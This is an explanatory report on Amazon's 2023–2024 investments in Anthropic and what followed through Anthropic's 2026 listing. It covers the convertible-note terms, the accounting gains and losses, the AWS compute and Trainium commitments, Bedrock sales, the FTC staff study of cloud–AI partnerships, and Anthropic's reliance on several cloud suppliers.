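# Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic, 2023 to 2024

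## The two deals and what was announced

Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, and in November 2024 it agreed to invest another $4 billion. Amazon received a minority position with no voting rights. Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its primary cloud provider and later also its primary training partner. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and held 14.6% of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*.

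### The two companies in 2023

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021, less than three years before Amazon first invested. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela. Google Cloud (2023) credited the founding team with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that came before ChatGPT. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* that the founders had left after becoming disillusioned with changes in OpenAI's strategy and culture.

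The new company described its work as AI safety and research and was organized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, a stated public purpose, and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

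Anthropic wanted to do its safety research on the most capable models, so it had to build them, which is expensive. To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers. The finished model needs chips again every time somebody uses it, which is called inference. In the spring of 2023 the news site TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion over two years. The company planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available and estimated that it would cost a billion dollars over 18 months, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. By September Anthropic had raised a little over $1 billion in total.

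Most advanced AI ran on chips called GPUs from one company, Nvidia, and they were so scarce that having money did not guarantee a supply. On Amazon's *Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive Andy Jassy told analysts it was "really hard to get the amount of GPUs that everybody wants."

AWS had computing power to offer. It rents out processing and storage in its own data centres and sells access to AI models. It was the largest such business in the last quarter of 2023, with 31% of the world market against 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google (Goldman, 2024, *Why Amazon's multi-billion dollar AI alliance with Anthropic isn't the game-changer*).

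Amazon's reputation was much weaker in generative AI, the branch of AI that produces text and images. It had neither a hit product nor a high-profile exclusive partner, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2023). Microsoft had both through OpenAI. It had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and ran the company's software in its data centres.

Amazon Bedrock and Trainium come up in every announcement that follows. Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use AI models made by Anthropic, Amazon and others. Trainium is Amazon's chip for training and running AI models, an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Amazon also makes Inferentia, a companion chip for inference.

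### Google's earlier deal

Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did. The Financial Times, as cited by Mollman, reported that Google paid $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%, while Bloomberg put the sum at almost $400 million. When Google and Anthropic announced a partnership on 3 February 2023, Google Cloud called itself Anthropic's "preferred cloud provider". It planned to build large clusters of GPUs and TPUs, Google's own AI chips, which Anthropic planned to use to train and deploy its systems. Anthropic (2023) omitted "preferred" from its own announcement, writing that it had selected Google Cloud as "its cloud provider".

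Neither phrase meant that Google's relationship with Anthropic was exclusive. Anthropic had been an AWS customer since 2021, and AWS began selling Claude through Bedrock in April 2023, two months after the Google announcement.

### September 2023: up to $4 billion

Amazon and Anthropic announced their deal on 25 September 2023. In the joint announcement, Amazon set out what Anthropic would do:

- It would make AWS its primary cloud provider for "mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models. It planned to run the majority of its workloads there.
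- It would build, train and deploy its future models on Trainium and Inferentia, and help Amazon develop later versions of both chips.
- It made a long-term commitment to offer future generations of its models on Bedrock. AWS customers would get early access to some features for customising those models with their own data.

Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake and to supply it with Amazon chips. It paid $1.25 billion at the start through a convertible note (a loan that can turn into shares) and kept the right to invest the rest by the end of March 2024. Amazon's engineers could also use Claude, through Bedrock, for products across the company.

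Anthropic described the chip arrangement more cautiously on its own site. *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023) says Anthropic would use Amazon's chips for training and deployment "in addition to existing solutions," a qualification missing from the joint text. Those solutions presumably included Google's hardware. Six weeks later, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) said Anthropic would use a new generation of TPUs for inference, so Anthropic kept its previous cloud provider after naming Amazon its primary one.

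In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that its governance structure "remains unchanged". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, would continue to guide it in accordance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it would test new models under that policy before deploying them, and that Amazon had committed to promoting safety practices on Bedrock. The joint announcement contains general language about responsible AI and refers to the voluntary safety commitments that both companies had made at the White House that July. It does not mention the Trust or the scaling policy, so the assurance about governance came from Anthropic alone.

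Anthropic said it made the deal because training leading models takes extensive resources, and Amazon's money and chips would keep it equipped to advance "the frontier of AI safety and research". Amodei also cited the customers Anthropic could reach through AWS, where Claude had gained many users since April.

Jassy spoke at first of better products for customers. A month later, on Amazon's earnings call, he told analysts that he expected generative AI to bring AWS tens of billions of dollars in revenue over the next several years, and he presented Anthropic as a selling point for both Bedrock and Amazon's chips. He said Anthropic's decision to train on Trainium was "really a statement". But Amazon had just agreed to fund Anthropic, so the decision is weaker evidence of the chip's quality than the same choice by an unconnected customer would have been.

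Reporters mostly read the deal as Amazon's answer to Microsoft. Poonam Goyal, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that it might not "move the financial needle" for AWS soon but showed that Amazon took Microsoft's perceived lead seriously, the Los Angeles Times reported. In *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF*, Meyer (2023) called the deal "a matter of staying relevant" for AWS and noted that, unlike Microsoft's arrangement, it was not exclusive.

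On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, commenters in the thread *Amazon to invest $4 billion in Anthropic* discussed how much influence Amazon would gain. One accepted that Amazon was formally just another minority investor but still expected more pressure to commercialise, since Amazon would hold "a load of levers to make things difficult for the company" through AWS. Another replied that Google's investment reduced each giant's leverage, because Anthropic could turn to the other for funds. That argument applies less well to computing, where Anthropic would have to move its work from one company's chips to another's. A third doubted that Anthropic could say anything useful in public about informal pressure, and advised readers to judge it by its commitments and conduct.

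On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, commenters argued about whether Anthropic should take such money at all. One commenter in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic* saw Anthropic as driven almost entirely by profit and expected it to give less and less attention to safety. Another answered that without Anthropic, Amazon would have put its billions into a developer with no interest in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. That commenter described Anthropic as collecting a kind of tax on AI investment, at a guessed rate of 50%, and spending it on safety. A critic replied that without Anthropic there would have been no rival to OpenAI worth Amazon's billions. Others named xAI and Inflection as possible alternatives. The thread did not settle the disagreement, which depends on what Amazon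 would otherwise have done with the money, and nobody outside Amazon could know that.

### March 2024: the remaining $2.75 billion

Amazon invested the remaining $2.75 billion of its first $4 billion on 27 March 2024, days before its right to do so expired. Day and Metz (2024), in *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings*, reported the deadline, and CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024) traced it to Amazon's annual filing for 2023.

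With the payment, Amazon restated the September terms, under which Anthropic would use AWS as its primary cloud provider, use Trainium and Inferentia chips for future models, and offer future generations of Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic made no new promises. Amazon now described some of the terms in the present tense, saying that Anthropic "is using" AWS as its primary cloud provider.

Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models earlier that month, and Amazon wrote that the largest outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 in reasoning, mathematics and coding. Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president for data and AI, said the combination of those models with Amazon's infrastructure was the reason for continuing.

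Goldman called the alliance necessary and beneficial for Amazon, but thought it showed how vulnerable the company had become. Anthropic's models could not set AWS apart from its competitors, because Google was an Anthropic partner too. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her the investment looked like "a little bit of a desperation call" by Jassy in response to shareholders.

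Woo objected to the chip plan because AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and she thought it "a huge ask" to have them rearrange that software for Amazon's chips. If she was right, Amazon needed Anthropic, as a leading developer, to convert its software and show others that it could be done, as well as to place a large order.

### November 2024: another $4 billion

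The second deal, on 22 November 2024, brought Amazon's total to $8 billion. Anthropic wrote that Amazon would remain a minority investor. Amazon said in its announcement that Anthropic was naming AWS its "primary training partner, in addition to continuing to be its primary ...".

Anthropic had already agreed in September 2023 to train its future models on Trainium, and the "mission critical workloads" it was bringing to AWS already included model development, so the new title changed less than it might seem to. Anthropic now described the engineering in much more detail. It said its staff were working closely with Annapurna Labs, the part of AWS that designs the chips. They were writing kernels, the low-level programs that run directly on Trainium's hardware, and contributing to Neuron, the AWS software for using the chip. This is roughly the conversion work that Woo had doubted developers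 would take on. Anthropic now planned to use the hardware to train its "most advanced foundation models", and its statement no longer included the phrase about existing solutions. "Primary" still allowed for other suppliers, as "preferred" had in Google's case.

Amazon agreed to invest the $4 billion and continue working with Anthropic on Trainium. For a period after each new Claude model came out, only AWS customers would be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data.

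The stated reasons for the investment shifted as Anthropic grew. In 2023, Anthropic had stressed what it needed for research. In 2024, Amodei credited Amazon with bringing Claude to millions of end users through tens of thousands of Bedrock customers, and looked forward to training on Trainium. Matt Garman, by then chief executive of AWS, also cited Bedrock and the chips, and praised Anthropic's "commitment to responsible development". Anthropic's 2024 announcement mentioned safety only in connection with customers' data and did not repeat the 2023 assurance about the Trust and the scaling policy.

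Associated Press' *Amazon to invest an additional $4 billion in AI startup Anthropic* (2024) described the deal as part of a rush by large technology companies to fund generative AI, and noted that regulators in the United States and abroad were examining such ties. Britain's competition authority had decided two months earlier that the first investment did not meet the thresholds for an in-depth investigation.

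## How $8 billion in loans became a non-voting stake

Amazon lent Anthropic the $8 billion over two years in return for convertible notes. Some of the notes became stock before Anthropic listed its shares, and others did on listing. A large part of them is still debt.

### How the notes work

The buyer of a convertible note lends the company cash, called the principal, which the company owes until it repays the note or the note converts into shares. The number of shares the holder can receive is the principal divided by a conversion price set in the contract, so a $100 note with a conversion price of $5 converts into 20 shares whether a share is then worth $6 or $600. If the company fails before the note converts, the holder is still a creditor, and creditors collect before shareholders.

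The first notes Amazon converted became non-voting preferred stock, whose owners are usually paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or closes. At the listing, that preferred stock became Class N common stock, and more notes converted directly into Class N. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N has the same rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, except on voting and conversion. Each Class A share has one vote, while Class N shares have none unless the law requires it. If the owner sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to Class A, which gives the buyer votes.

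### When Amazon paid

Amazon paid the first $4 billion in the two payments it announced. It provided the second $4 billion, announced in November 2024, in stages. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025, it had invested a total of $5.3 billion in Anthropic's notes by the end of 2024. That is about $1.3 billion more than the first $4 billion, and Amazon presumably paid it in the weeks after the new deal. It bought two more notes in 2025.

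| When Amazon paid | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Late 2024 | about $1.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $1.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $1.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026 confirms the $8.0 billion total. Parts of the notes converted into preferred stock in the first and third quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the final prospectus for the share sale, reports that notes with $6.2 billion of principal remained when Anthropic went public. Roughly $1.8 billion had therefore converted by then.

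### What each billion bought

The remaining notes from 2023 convert at about $2.09 a share and those from 2024 at about $5.05, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83. The table shows what $1 billion buys at each conversion price and, for comparison, at the $58.90 that investors paid in Anthropic's last private funding round, in May and June 2026. All prices are adjusted for a September 2026 split that turned each share into ten.

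| Price per share | Shares for $1 billion | Value at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2.09 | 478 million | $39.7 billion |
| $5.05 | 198 million | $16.4 billion |
| $58.90 | 17 million | $1.4 billion |

Totaling the notes requires knowing how much principal converts at each price. In Cape Fear Advisors' figures, the $6.2 billion converts into 1.84 billion shares, which matches about $2.2 billion at $2.09 and $4.0 billion at $5.05. The higher price thus seems to cover the whole of the second $4 billion, including the $2.7 billion that Amazon paid in 2025, and the lower price seems to cover what was left of the first $4 billion. Payment date does not explain the split, because Amazon paid only $1.25 billion in 2023, and if only that money converted at $2.09, the notes would yield fewer than 1.6 billion shares.

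If this reading is right, Amazon was still paying the 2024 price at the end of 2025. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The final $1.4 billion would convert into about 277 million shares, worth $23 billion at the listing price. Anthropic gave up a much larger stake for that cash than a new investor would have demanded by then. But it had agreed to the terms a year earlier, when nobody knew its value would rise so fast.

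The two prices may not apply to the $1.8 billion that converted before the listing. Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it filed in October (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

The number of shares behind Amazon's notes was fixed, so their value rose with the share price. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, had instead agreed to invest a fixed $26.0 billion at the price the public paid. Anthropic had marketed its shares at $70 to $78, but the final price was $83. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that, compared with the $74 midpoint, this price gave the suppliers 38 million fewer shares and made the shares behind Amazon's notes worth $16.6 billion more.

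### Amazon's purchases in 2026

Amazon invested another $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total to about $18 billion. According to 董's article *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Amazon bought non-voting preferred stock directly this time, in two purchases of $5 billion each. Each dollar bought far fewer shares than it had through the notes, because Anthropic's valuation had risen so much.

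Alongside the first purchase, Amazon agreed to make up to $20 billion more available through a facility described in its first-quarter report. Anthropic could draw nothing at the start. Portions become available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take the money. In exchange, Anthropic issues common stock now that it is public, though before the listing it would have issued new convertible notes. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029. The public version of the contract omits how much capacity Amazon must deliver for each portion.

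The same agreement gave Amazon an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's future funding rounds. Any amount it invested this way would reduce the $20 billion. The second $5 billion purchase used up that option and left up to $15 billion for Anthropic to draw.

Amazon also invested $15.0 billion in Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy another $35.0 billion of OpenAI's stock, subject to conditions.

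### The stake at the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Amazon held 1.94 billion Class N shares, or 14.6% of the company, worth about $161 billion at $83 each. About 1.64 billion of them came from preferred stock that Amazon had acquired through earlier note conversions and purchases in 2026. The other 293 million came from notes that converted at the listing.

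Notes convertible into another 1.55 billion shares remained debt. If they all converted, Amazon would own 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg valued the additional shares at roughly $128 billion, so the $161 billion figure leaves out much of what Amazon's investment was worth that day.

Some reports give slightly different numbers. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, used a filing from two days before trading began, which showed 1.92 billion shares and 14.7%. Anthropic then enlarged the offering. Liverance also calculated that the stake was 5.5% of Amazon's market value, or about $15 per Amazon share. Amazon has said it is holding its shares, so the gain is unrealized.

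### The 12% limit

Amazon's notes can convert only while its holding stays at or below 12% of Anthropic. Amazon can waive that limit but chose not to for the listing. It still ended up with 14.6% because the two percentages are calculated from different share counts.

The 14.6% is Amazon's portion of the 13.2 billion shares that existed just after the offering. The limit is a percentage of what 董 described as "partially diluted" stock, which also counts some shares the company has promised but not yet issued. If Amazon converted as many notes as the limit allowed, its 1.94 billion shares were 12% of about 16.1 billion. That total is plausible because it falls between the 13.2 billion shares in existence and the 18.1 billion that Cape Fear Advisors reached by adding employees' options and unvested stock, Amazon's remaining notes, and other shares that Anthropic may have to issue.

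Press reports of Anthropic's total value differ for the same reason. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the narrow share count and $1.5 trillion on the wide one. Multiplying 14.6% by the $1.5 trillion in the headlines would overstate Amazon's holding by almost $60 billion.

The notes above the limit became "rollover notes". They convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit, for example because Anthropic has issued more shares to others or Amazon has sold some of its own. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by their due date.

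Amazon loses little by waiting to convert. The number of shares it can claim does not shrink if the price rises, and until conversion it keeps a creditor's claim to repayment. It also has some protection against a collapse in Anthropic's stock, because the rollover notes convert at the lowest of their existing price, the offering price and a ten-day average of the market price. If the stock fell below the existing conversion price, Amazon would get more shares. A waiver would not have given Amazon any votes, because the notes convert into non-voting Class N shares. The limit slows the growth of Amazon's shareholding, but it is a weak safeguard for Anthropic because Amazon can waive it.

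### Why Amazon reported gains and Anthropic reported losses

As Anthropic became more valuable, Amazon booked tens of billions of dollars in gains and Anthropic booked even larger losses. Much of this came from the same notes, which are an asset for Amazon and a debt for Anthropic.

Amazon accounts for its notes and its preferred stock differently. It estimates the market value of the notes every quarter but keeps any increase out of its profit until the notes convert. It values the preferred stock at the last observable price, usually from a funding round, and when a new round sets a higher price, it adds the increase to its profit immediately.

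In 2025 these rules added about $12.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit. Conversions added $3.3 billion and $2.3 billion, and a higher price for the preferred stock added $7.2 billion. At the end of that year, Amazon also had $39.5 billion of gains on unconverted notes that it had not yet counted as profit.

Amazon's gains grew in 2026. In the first quarter it recorded $4.5 billion from converting notes to stock and $12.3 billion from a higher stock price, together about 42% of its pre-tax profit for the quarter. Amazon told Fortune that the increase was triggered by the conversion of some notes and the funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Nolan reported. Over the first nine months, Amazon's gains on private investments came to $62.9 billion, mostly from Anthropic stock. About $50 billion of that came in the second quarter, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion.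 Amazon received no cash from any of these gains.

Anthropic has to count the notes as a liability at their current value and record each increase as a loss. It had borrowed $6.2 billion on the remaining notes, but it owed Amazon a fixed number of shares, and those shares kept rising in value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the loss at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026. 董 puts the first-half loss at $72.4 billion, which leaves about $22 billion for the third quarter.

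Anthropic's operating loss in that third quarter, which excludes the revaluation, was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The non-cash charge on the notes was almost forty times as large, so Anthropic's net result for 2026 is a poor guide to whether its business covers its costs.

On 30 September 2026, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors expected some difference, partly because a company's valuation of its own debt reflects its own credit, but found no explanation for a gap of $15.7 billion. Amazon's own valuations were also inconsistent. It valued Anthropic at about $79 a share through the notes, where it took the coming share sale into account, and at about $56 a share through the preferred stock, where it relied on earlier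 funding rounds.

The listing gave both companies a market price to use, but it did not end the charges. Until the rollover notes convert, each $1 rise in Anthropic's share price will reduce its reported profit by roughly $1.5 billion, and each $1 fall will increase it by about the same amount.

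## Cloud, chips and sales: what Anthropic gives Amazon in return

Amazon's stake gains value when Anthropic's share price rises, and Amazon also earns money from Anthropic's daily business. Anthropic rents computing power from AWS, trains Claude on Trainium chips and helps design them. It also sells Claude through Bedrock, and AWS keeps a fee from those sales.

### Computing power

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, and Amazon announced the commitment together with its new investment. According to the final prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage," Lichtenberg reported.

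AWS agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of capacity, measured by the electricity its data centres can draw. Anthropic said the deal covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and three generations of Trainium chips, with an option to buy later generations. The deal also adds capacity in Asia and Europe for answering users' requests.

Spread evenly, the minimum comes to $2.75 billion a quarter. That is about 7% of AWS's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *$960 Billion* (2026) put at $37.59 billion. It is a bigger part of Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that computing took 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. That works out to about $9.9 billion, of which the AWS minimum would be roughly 28%, and Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum.

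Both companies still call AWS Anthropic's "primary" training and cloud provider. Their announcements don't specify a minimum share of work for AWS, although in 2023 Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads there. Britain's competition authority found the arrangement non-exclusive. Anthropic must also pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, again regardless of usage. That averages about $16.5 billion a year, more than the $11 billion a year guaranteed to AWS. AWS could still be primary in the work it does, for example if it handles most of the training.

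### Trainium and Project Rainier

Anthropic also contributes engineering. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying huge grids of numbers. Software can translate those multiplications into a chip's instructions automatically, but the result often leaves parts of the chip waiting for data. Anthropic's engineers therefore write some Trainium kernels by hand. They specify how to cut each grid into pieces, when to move a piece into the chip's fastest memory, and in what order to multiply. A training run repeats these operations so many times that saving a little time on each one saves a lot of money.

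This work shows Amazon's chip designers at Annapurna Labs what slows Claude down. Amazon wrote that by April 2026 the two engineering teams were in touch almost daily about everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. Amazon can sell computing time on the improved chips to its other customers, and it says Trainium has more than 100,000 users. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Amazon's whole chip business, which includes Graviton and other processors, had passed $20 billion in annualised revenue by early 2026.

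The partnership's largest result so far is Project Rainier, a cluster of linked chips on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. In April 2026, Amazon said the cluster had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips and had been the world's largest AI cluster at launch. Anthropic expected significant additional Trainium2 capacity in the second quarter and large-scale Trainium3 capacity later in the year.

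It is unclear how freely Anthropic chose Amazon's chips. In November 2024, while the companies were discussing the second investment, Anissa Gardizy of the technology news site The Information reported that Amazon had offered the money on the condition that Anthropic use its chips. Neither company described such a condition when they announced the deal. Anthropic presented the $4 billion and AWS's new role in training as parts of one expanded partnership, which is consistent with the report but does not confirm it.

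### Sales through Bedrock

A company that uses AWS can reach Claude through its existing account, keep its usual security controls and pay on its AWS bill. AWS collects the money and keeps a fee. More than 100,000 customers ran Claude on AWS by April 2026, according to Amazon, up from tens of thousands in late 2024. That month the companies also announced a second way for AWS customers to reach Claude, through Anthropic's own developer console, without a separate contract or bill.

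AWS brings in customers that Anthropic would struggle to serve alone. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that government customers could use Claude in AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions, which handle classified work. AWS customers got early access to fine-tuning, which gave AWS a temporary advantage over other sellers of Claude. Businesses that fine-tuned Claude on Bedrock kept their training data within AWS.

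Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. These figures come from 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting on a draft of the prospectus. Lichtenberg reported that the share was about 44% for the first nine months of 2026. The share combines sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so AWS alone brought in less.

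In 2025 Amazon and Google sold $2.16 billion worth of Claude and kept about $351 million, or 16%. As sales grew, Anthropic paid the cloud companies that sell Claude $2.7 billion more in fees in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg figures that Lichtenberg cited.

Anthropic counts the full price a cloud customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says accounting rules call for it because Anthropic is the principal seller. Subtracting the 2025 fees makes Anthropic look only slightly less dependent on the cloud marketplaces, lowering their share of its revenue from 47% to about 43%.

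Amazon and Google also collect payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, customers reportedly owed Anthropic $909 million, and the two cloud companies were collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay in these collections could hurt its cash flow, even when it had a direct contract with the customer.

### How invested money comes back

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), US Federal Trade Commission staff used the term "circular spending" for the way cloud companies recover some of what they invest in AI developers. They cited press reports that Anthropic had agreed in September 2023 to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years, the same amount as Amazon's first investment.

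Amazon gives Anthropic cash in exchange for convertible notes. Anthropic spends the cash on AWS computing power over several years, and AWS records the spending as revenue while Amazon keeps the notes.

But AWS has to spend part of what Anthropic pays it on chips and electricity to provide the service. AWS's operating margin was 37.7% in early 2026. At that rate, $4 billion in revenue would leave about $1.5 billion in operating profit, and probably less if Anthropic gets a discount. FTC staff found that some AI partners received much larger discounts than the cloud companies advertised. Amazon in effect paid for part of its stake with computing services that cost it less to provide than Anthropic paid for them.

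The arrangement also limits what a cloud company can lose. One company noted in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its AI partner ran out of money. At least one had said publicly that it decided on the investment separately from the cloud contract, but staff found documents suggesting that more than one company saw the two as linked.

Amazon's investment can cover a much smaller share of the 2026 commitment. The $110 billion minimum is about six times everything Amazon has invested, so Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers or other investors. Amazon could fund a little more through the $15 billion left in its financing facility.

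### The FTC staff study

The FTC's study covered Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. In January 2024 the FTC ordered all five companies to supply their contracts, their reasons for the deals and the analyses that senior managers had received. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand such information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies replied through September 2024, so the confidential evidence predates Amazon's second $4 billion investment.

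To protect business secrets, staff removed names from most of what they learned from internal documents. Where they named Amazon and Anthropic, they relied on press reports and the companies' own statements.

| Subject | Findings that name Amazon and Anthropic | Findings without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Anthropic committed $4 billion to AWS over five years | One cloud company listed a large cloud contract first among its reasons for a partnership |
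| Switching | Using Trainium could make it harder for Anthropic to move to other clouds | More than one partnership restricted the developer's dealings with other clouds |
| Information | Anthropic works with Annapurna Labs on future chips | At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends |

Leaving AWS is hard for technical as well as contractual reasons. Neuron, the AWS software for Trainium, worked only with Amazon's chips, so a developer that left would have to rewrite the code that controls the chips. Staff also pointed to OpenAI, which was apparently still moving its work to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so.

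The findings about sensitive information are more troubling but harder to apply to Amazon, because any of them could describe Amazon, Google or Microsoft. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning its infrastructure. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In another document, a company discussed the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. FTC staff later listed further questions in a blog post, including how the cloud companies they had studied might steer customers toward their own models.

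Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the study but dissented from its fifth part, on possible future effects. Ferguson (2025) wrote in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that the agency should not have speculated from a quick study of only three partnerships. He advised readers to skip the fifth part or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

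Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but valued the study's detail on how the deals worked. She thought it left no doubt that the three cloud companies had significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She also wanted the agency to consider whether contracts between such companies might restrict free speech.

Their dissent covers the study's discussion of switching costs, but not the staff's earlier account of spending commitments, discounts and shared financial data. Ferguson was right that the study could not establish harm to competition, and staff had written that this was beyond its scope. But checking whether a chip's software runs on other chips doesn't require a forecast.

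### Supplier, investor and rival

Anthropic described similar concerns in its 2026 prospectus, writing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors," and that the resulting conflicts were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate." Amazon sells its own Nova models alongside Claude.

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and that what they learn about its operations could help their competing products. It said they might also keep scarce computing power for themselves or give it to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested." That warning applies to Amazon, which has invested in OpenAI.

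Companies list many risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon has done any of this. Anthropic also presented the partnerships as an advantage, because the cloud companies' sales forces give it a reach it believed no single organisation could easily match.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began the study, was more critical. She told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

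### Does Anthropic depend on Amazon?

Anthropic also buys computing power from companies other than Amazon. Besides its contract with Google, it committed $30 billion to Microsoft's Azure cloud in November 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. It also rents a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX's AI subsidiary for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX filings reported by the market newsletter Augment Pulse. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion more to Akamai, which disclosed the commitment in its filings, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

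| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | through May 2029 |
| Microsoft | $30 billion | announced November 2025 |
| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | disclosed in 2026 |

Anthropic's actual spending could far exceed these minimums. The Information reported in May 2026 that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Even if that total includes the whole AWS minimum, AWS accounts for only about a quarter of it.

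This gives Anthropic bargaining power over new orders. It already runs Claude on Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it has done much of the conversion work needed to switch suppliers. If Amazon raised its prices or fell behind on chips, Anthropic could place its next large order elsewhere. Amazon would lose revenue and the engineering help of a leading AI developer, and any harm to Anthropic would also reduce the value of Amazon's stake.

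Anthropic has much less bargaining power over what it has already promised to buy. It cannot threaten to withdraw the $110 billion, and it would have trouble replacing five gigawatts of capacity quickly while chips are scarce. It could move sales away from AWS somewhat more easily, because customers can buy Claude directly or from another cloud company. But many chose Bedrock because their data and budgets were already with AWS.

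Anthropic's main alternatives to Amazon also have conflicts of interest. Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, sell Claude and develop competing models, and SpaceX owns a competing AI developer. Anthropic depends less on Amazon than it did in 2023 because it has spread its orders among more suppliers, but it still relies on a small group of competitors for most of its computing power.

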